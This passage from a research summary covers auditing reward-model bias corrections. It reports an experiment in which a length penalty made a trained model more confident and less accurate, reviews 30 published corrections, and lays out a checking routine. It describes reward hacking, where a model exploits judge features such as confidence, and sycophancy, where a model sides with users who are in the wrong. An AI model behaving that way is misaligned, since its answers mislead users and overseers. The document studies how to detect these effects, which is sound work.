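Lamparth and colleagues demonstrated substitution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained it with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and favours those with above-average scores. The judge was an 8-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork-V2 series, and the score included a penalty for length:

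$$\tilde R(x,y)=R_{\text{RM}}(x,y)-\lambda\,\frac{n_{\text{tok}}}{100}$$

Here $n_{\text{tok}}$ is the number of tokens in the answer. With $\lambda=8$, an answer loses 8 points for an extra 100 tokens. The experiment used $\lambda=0$, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each value.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
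| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Neither accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU nor the model's tendency to switch answers under pressure from a user changed by a statistically significant amount. Training without the penalty left confidence and TriviaQA accuracy at their original levels, which rules out reinforcement learning alone as the cause.

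An auditor who checked only length and MMLU would have called the penalty a success. The reason confidence rose is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues point out that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models tend to penalise hedging anyway. But because hedges take up tokens, the length penalty alone might lead a model to drop them, even if confidence had no effect on the judge's scores. Repeating the training with a judge whose preference for confidence had been removed would help separate the two explanations. The 15-point loss of accuracy also seems too large to result from a 0.04 rise in confidence, and the penalty may have cut words that helped the model find the answer.

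The penalty was also a fixed amount, not an estimate of the judge's length bias. *One Bias After Another* found that a Skywork reward model of the same size scored expanded mathematics solutions lower, so the judge in this experiment may have had little length preference to remove. The result is therefore evidence that a length penalty can do hidden harm, but weaker evidence that removing a measured bias will.

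Other data suggest that a length penalty could favour sycophantic answers too. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 answers from eight language models to Reddit posts in which, according to other users, the poster was in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter on average (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models gave only a yes-or-no verdict, without an explanation, there was no reliable link with length. The GRPO experiment found no clear change in sycophancy, so a correlation of this kind makes substitution possible but not inevitable.

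### Thirty published corrections

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning and found that none reported enough evidence to establish successful removal by their criteria.

| Evidence on the trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True reward fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True reward rose, but the work did not track a stated set of other spurious features | 12 |
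| No measurement of the change in true reward | 13 |

Two of the five methods in the first row, the post-hoc calibration and the removal of linear directions in *One Bias After Another*, showed the fall only in the new tests by Lamparth and colleagues. Removing the directions still improved the true reward for four of the five reward models. *One Bias After Another* shares authors with the review, so the reviewers also applied their criteria to their own work.

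The survey doesn't show that the other corrections failed, since its standard is demanding and most of the works appeared before anyone had proposed it. Still, none of the 30 works measured how confident the trained model's answers were, and that omission matters. The tests of RRM, for example, report the length and win rate of the selected answers, but a judge that favoured confident answers could also have raised the win rate.

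High audit scores have also failed to predict training results for uncorrected reward models. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison and colleagues, 2024), in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest language model after reinforcement learning.

### A checking routine

To check a correction, an auditor needs the judge before and after it, and at least two reference policies from different model families. For each combination of judge and reference policy, the auditor either has the judge select the best of N answers or briefly trains the policy against the judge. Best-of-N sampling takes less compute, but it can choose only among answers that the reference policy already gives. A correction that passes with best-of-N could still fail in longer training.

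The auditor then measures correctness on questions with verified answers. These should include free-form questions, because the damage in the GRPO experiment did not appear on multiple-choice questions. For open-ended prompts, the auditor needs ratings from people or from a judge that had no part in training.

On the same sets of answers, the auditor also measures length, confidence and sycophancy. For confidence, the model can give a probability with each answer, and the auditor can check the average probability and how well the probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. For sycophancy, the auditor can count how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees. The auditor should also measure any other feature that the correction might affect, such as formatting.

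These comparisons need large samples. If about half the answers are correct, the 95% margin of error for the difference in accuracy between two models is about 6 percentage points with 500 questions per model and about 3 with 2,000.

If correctness falls, the auditor can repeat the test with a quarter, half and three-quarters of the correction. The auditor can also rescale the corrected scores to their original spread and test again, in case the correction changed the strength of training more than it changed what the judge rewards. If the two reference policies give different results, the auditor should report both, because an average could hide that the correction helps one model and harms the other.
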